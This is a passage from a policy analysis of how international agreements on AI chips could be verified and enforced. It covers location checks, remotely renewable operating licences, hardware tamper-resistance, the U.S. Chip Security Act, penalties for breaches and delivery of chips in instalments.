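Scher and Thiergart see theft of the chip's secret key as the main security problem. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in a device in Johor and have that device respond to location checks in place of a chip in China. A host government could also tamper with the landmarks on its territory. Location checks are therefore best suited to catching smugglers and embarrassing negligent transit states.

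### Operating licences

Detecting a breach doesn't take away the cheater's chips, but an operating licence would let the other members disable them remotely. Each chip would work only while it held a valid digital certificate, which a licensing body would renew at intervals and could withhold after a breach. This would deter importers that planned to break their promises after delivery and make smuggled chips worth much less.

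Ansari describes two versions. In one, the chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance when the licence expires. In the other, thousands of small security circuits each hold an allowance of computation, and the chip stops working properly when the allowance runs out. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 0.5 per cent of an H100's transistors.

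The longer a licence lasts, the more training a cheater can do before it expires. With a 90-day licence, a cheater with 100,000 H100s would have time for seven training runs of 10²⁶ operations. An allowance measured in operations rather than days would avoid this, but the technology for it is less mature.

Ansari, writing in April 2026, cites estimates ranging from 18 months to four years for developing such hardware, followed by another four years before enough chips have it. If companies started at the end of 2026, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

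Aarne and Petrie (2025) are more optimistic in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They propose a separate security processor, in a tamper-resistant enclosure, that would monitor and limit the AI chip beside it. They think a basic version could expand fairly quickly, with much stronger security to follow. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Adding it to existing chips would matter a great deal because millions already in use have no such control.

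The disagreement is partly about how secure the hardware has to be. A device secure enough to stop an ordinary smuggler could be ready years before one that can stop a government.

### When the defector has the chips and the keys

A government that has a chip can take it apart, and a well-equipped state laboratory could read the chip's secrets with tiny probes or rewire its circuits with an ion beam. The H100 has security features, but Nvidia designed them mainly to protect cloud customers' data, and they do not protect the processor's operation against physical attack.

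Ansari argues that such attacks do not scale, because technicians have to work on each chip individually. That would hinder a forbidden training run that needs tens of thousands of chips. It would give less protection against theft of a powerful AI model, which Aarne and Petrie say may require compromising only one device.

A state that makes chips has a better option, which is to hide a flaw in the design or at the factory so that every chip has it. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would have representatives of each bloc present during production and would subject about one finished device in 1,000 to extensive testing. If a batch contained 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of testing at least one would be

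1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Testing three in 1,000 would raise this to 95 per cent, provided that the testers recognised the flaw when they saw it.

Ansari does not expect any hardware to be unbreakable by states, so the realistic standard is that tampering should leave evidence for inspectors to find later, as with nuclear safeguards. The risk of being caught may deter a government that wants to stay in the agreement and keep its reputation, but not one that has openly left, which cares only whether its chips still work.

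The members must also decide who can renew the licences. If only the United States could renew them, it could shut down data centres in Brazil or France during an unrelated quarrel. Ansari considers remote shutdown politically speculative for this reason, even if engineers can build it. If the members shared the power and all had to approve a renewal, any one of them could switch off everybody's chips. If one approval were enough, a defector could renew its own licences. Requiring approval from four of five members would let the others exclude one defector while preventing any single member from blocking a renewal. Ansari found no detailed design for such an arrangement.

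It also would not help if the United States and China were the only two parties. For rivals like these, Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two security processors in each device, one from each side, and locking the device if their outputs disagree. Neither side could then exploit a secret weakness in its own processor. This might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost. Either government could still refuse to renew the other's licences, and a government that expected to be the target would have little reason to install the system.

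### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some of these measures by law. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), the House's final version includes the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, and Congress was on track to pass it within days. Nvidia and the White House got a similar chip measure removed from the previous year's bill. Support grew after senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips being diverted to China.

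The Chip Security Act is weaker than one of its supporters first wanted. In 2025 Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up, but the Act does not include the start-up lock. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that a draft avoided mandatory off-switches and left performance limits to a feasibility study. An August 2025 text would have required every covered chip to have a location-verification mechanism before it was exported (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

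Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a more flexible version of the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. That version gives the Commerce Department one year to require a mechanism that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Commerce can choose response-time checks, but it can also accept audits or another method instead.

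Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the Act calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random. A company that knew the date could hide the evidence before the auditors arrived. The Commerce Department could fix this in its regulations, since a periodic audit can still be unannounced.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Trade groups also want proof that the technology works at a global scale before Congress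 requires it, which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a supporter of the bill, calls a Catch-22.

Nvidia's commercial worry is more persuasive. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the company fears that foreign customers will stop trusting it if its chips are tracked in any way. A response-time check does not let anyone switch off a chip, but a buyer in Brazil may not believe that. Such buyers might be reassured if members jointly controlled the landmarks and their records, which would also let other members see evidence that the United States might otherwise keep to itself.

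The AI Overwatch Act bears on the risk that the United States itself will break an agreement. It aims to bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Because a law is harder to reverse than a BIS regulation, the act would give allies somewhat more assurance that Washington will keep to its policy. But 18 months is short for a government deciding whether to forgo sales for a decade.

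### Penalties that members would actually impose

Refusing to sell new chips mainly deters importers. Whether the threat is credible depends on demand from other buyers. A Brazilian order for 100,000 H100s would be worth about $3.1 billion to Nvidia. If the United States blocked it and other customers took 90 per cent of the chips at the same price, Nvidia would lose $310 million in sales. In a slump it might lose nearly the full $3.1 billion, and would lobby against the penalty as Toshiba's American customers did in the 1980s. Every supplier would also have to refuse, because one that kept selling could take the whole order.

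Withholding spare chips would be a weak penalty. An American supercomputing centre that ran 1,056 of Nvidia's A100s and H100s had to replace only about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, a country with 100,000 chips would lose about 2,200 in five years. Lithography machines are more vulnerable because a factory has few of them and they need regular servicing. But the Dutch government could withhold ASML's servicing only once before Chinese firms set about replacing the company, so it would probably save this penalty for a very serious breach.

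A supplier is harder to punish. If the Netherlands sold EUV machines to China, the United States could withhold the American parts that ASML needs. ASML would then struggle to build machines for TSMC, Samsung and Intel. The threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would damage the other members' chip production.

Trade sanctions on unrelated goods avoid this problem. Governments can adjust them to the size of the breach and use them against a transit state that sells no chips of its own. But a penalty deters only if a state can avoid it by complying, and the Dutch government, which already faces American tariffs for other reasons, may doubt that keeping its promises on chips would prevent more tariffs.

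The members could instead respond to a breach by dropping their own obligations. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the other parties suspend or end a treaty after a material breach if they all agree. A party that the breach especially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the defector. The threat is credible because the members that carry it out gain sales. It would deter a South Korean government that hoped to sell memory to China at a high price while Micron held back, since Micron would soon be selling there too.

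Unfortunately, China could then buy from both. Release works better in an agreement between rivals, where the United States could answer a forbidden Chinese training run by resuming its own. In a pact to deny chips to China, release punishes the defector by defeating the pact's purpose. It also gives any member that regrets joining a reason to accuse another of cheating.

Members could make penalties more credible by agreeing in advance that they will apply automatically. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, United Nations sanctions returned 30 days after a participant reported a serious breach unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. Russia and China could not veto the return of sanctions, but they refused to recognise it, and the procedure could not make them enforce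 the sanctions. A chip agreement could also have penalties take effect unless members vote to stop them, perhaps with a fund to compensate firms that lose sales when their governments impose a penalty.

### Delivery in instalments

Suppliers can also limit how much an importer gains by cheating. Suppose Brazil receives its 100,000 H100s in eight quarterly instalments of 12,500, with an inspection before each. The first instalment would take about 94 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, compared with 12 days for the full order. Inspectors would have three months to notice a forbidden training run, and suppliers could then withhold the remaining 87,500 chips.

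The difficulty comes near the end, when Brazil has more to gain from cheating and less to lose. Suppose misusing a chip makes it worth 50% more to Brazil. After five instalments, Brazil would gain the equivalent of 2.5 instalments by cheating and lose the three still to come, so it would do better to comply. After six, it would gain the equivalent of three and lose only two, so it would do better to cheat.

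Suppliers can avoid this by never making a last delivery. Chips quickly become outdated, as Belfield points out, so Brazil will keep wanting new ones. If a chip's value halves every year and deliveries continue each quarter, Brazil's stock is never worth more than about 6.3 new instalments. If its government values each quarter at 90 per cent of the one before, all future deliveries together are worth nine instalments. By cheating, Brazil would therefore gain the equivalent of 3.1 instalments and lose nine. It would be tempted only if misuse added more than 1.4 times the chips' ordinary value, as it might if the government believed that a forbidden model would give it a decisive lead.

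This protection makes honest buyers wait. Brazil would receive the last of its original 100,000 chips 21 months after the first, by which time a newer generation would probably be on sale. Suppliers would also have to add up each buyer's orders from every supplier. Otherwise Brazil could order a first instalment from each of Nvidia, AMD and a Chinese company, and receive all three within a quarter.
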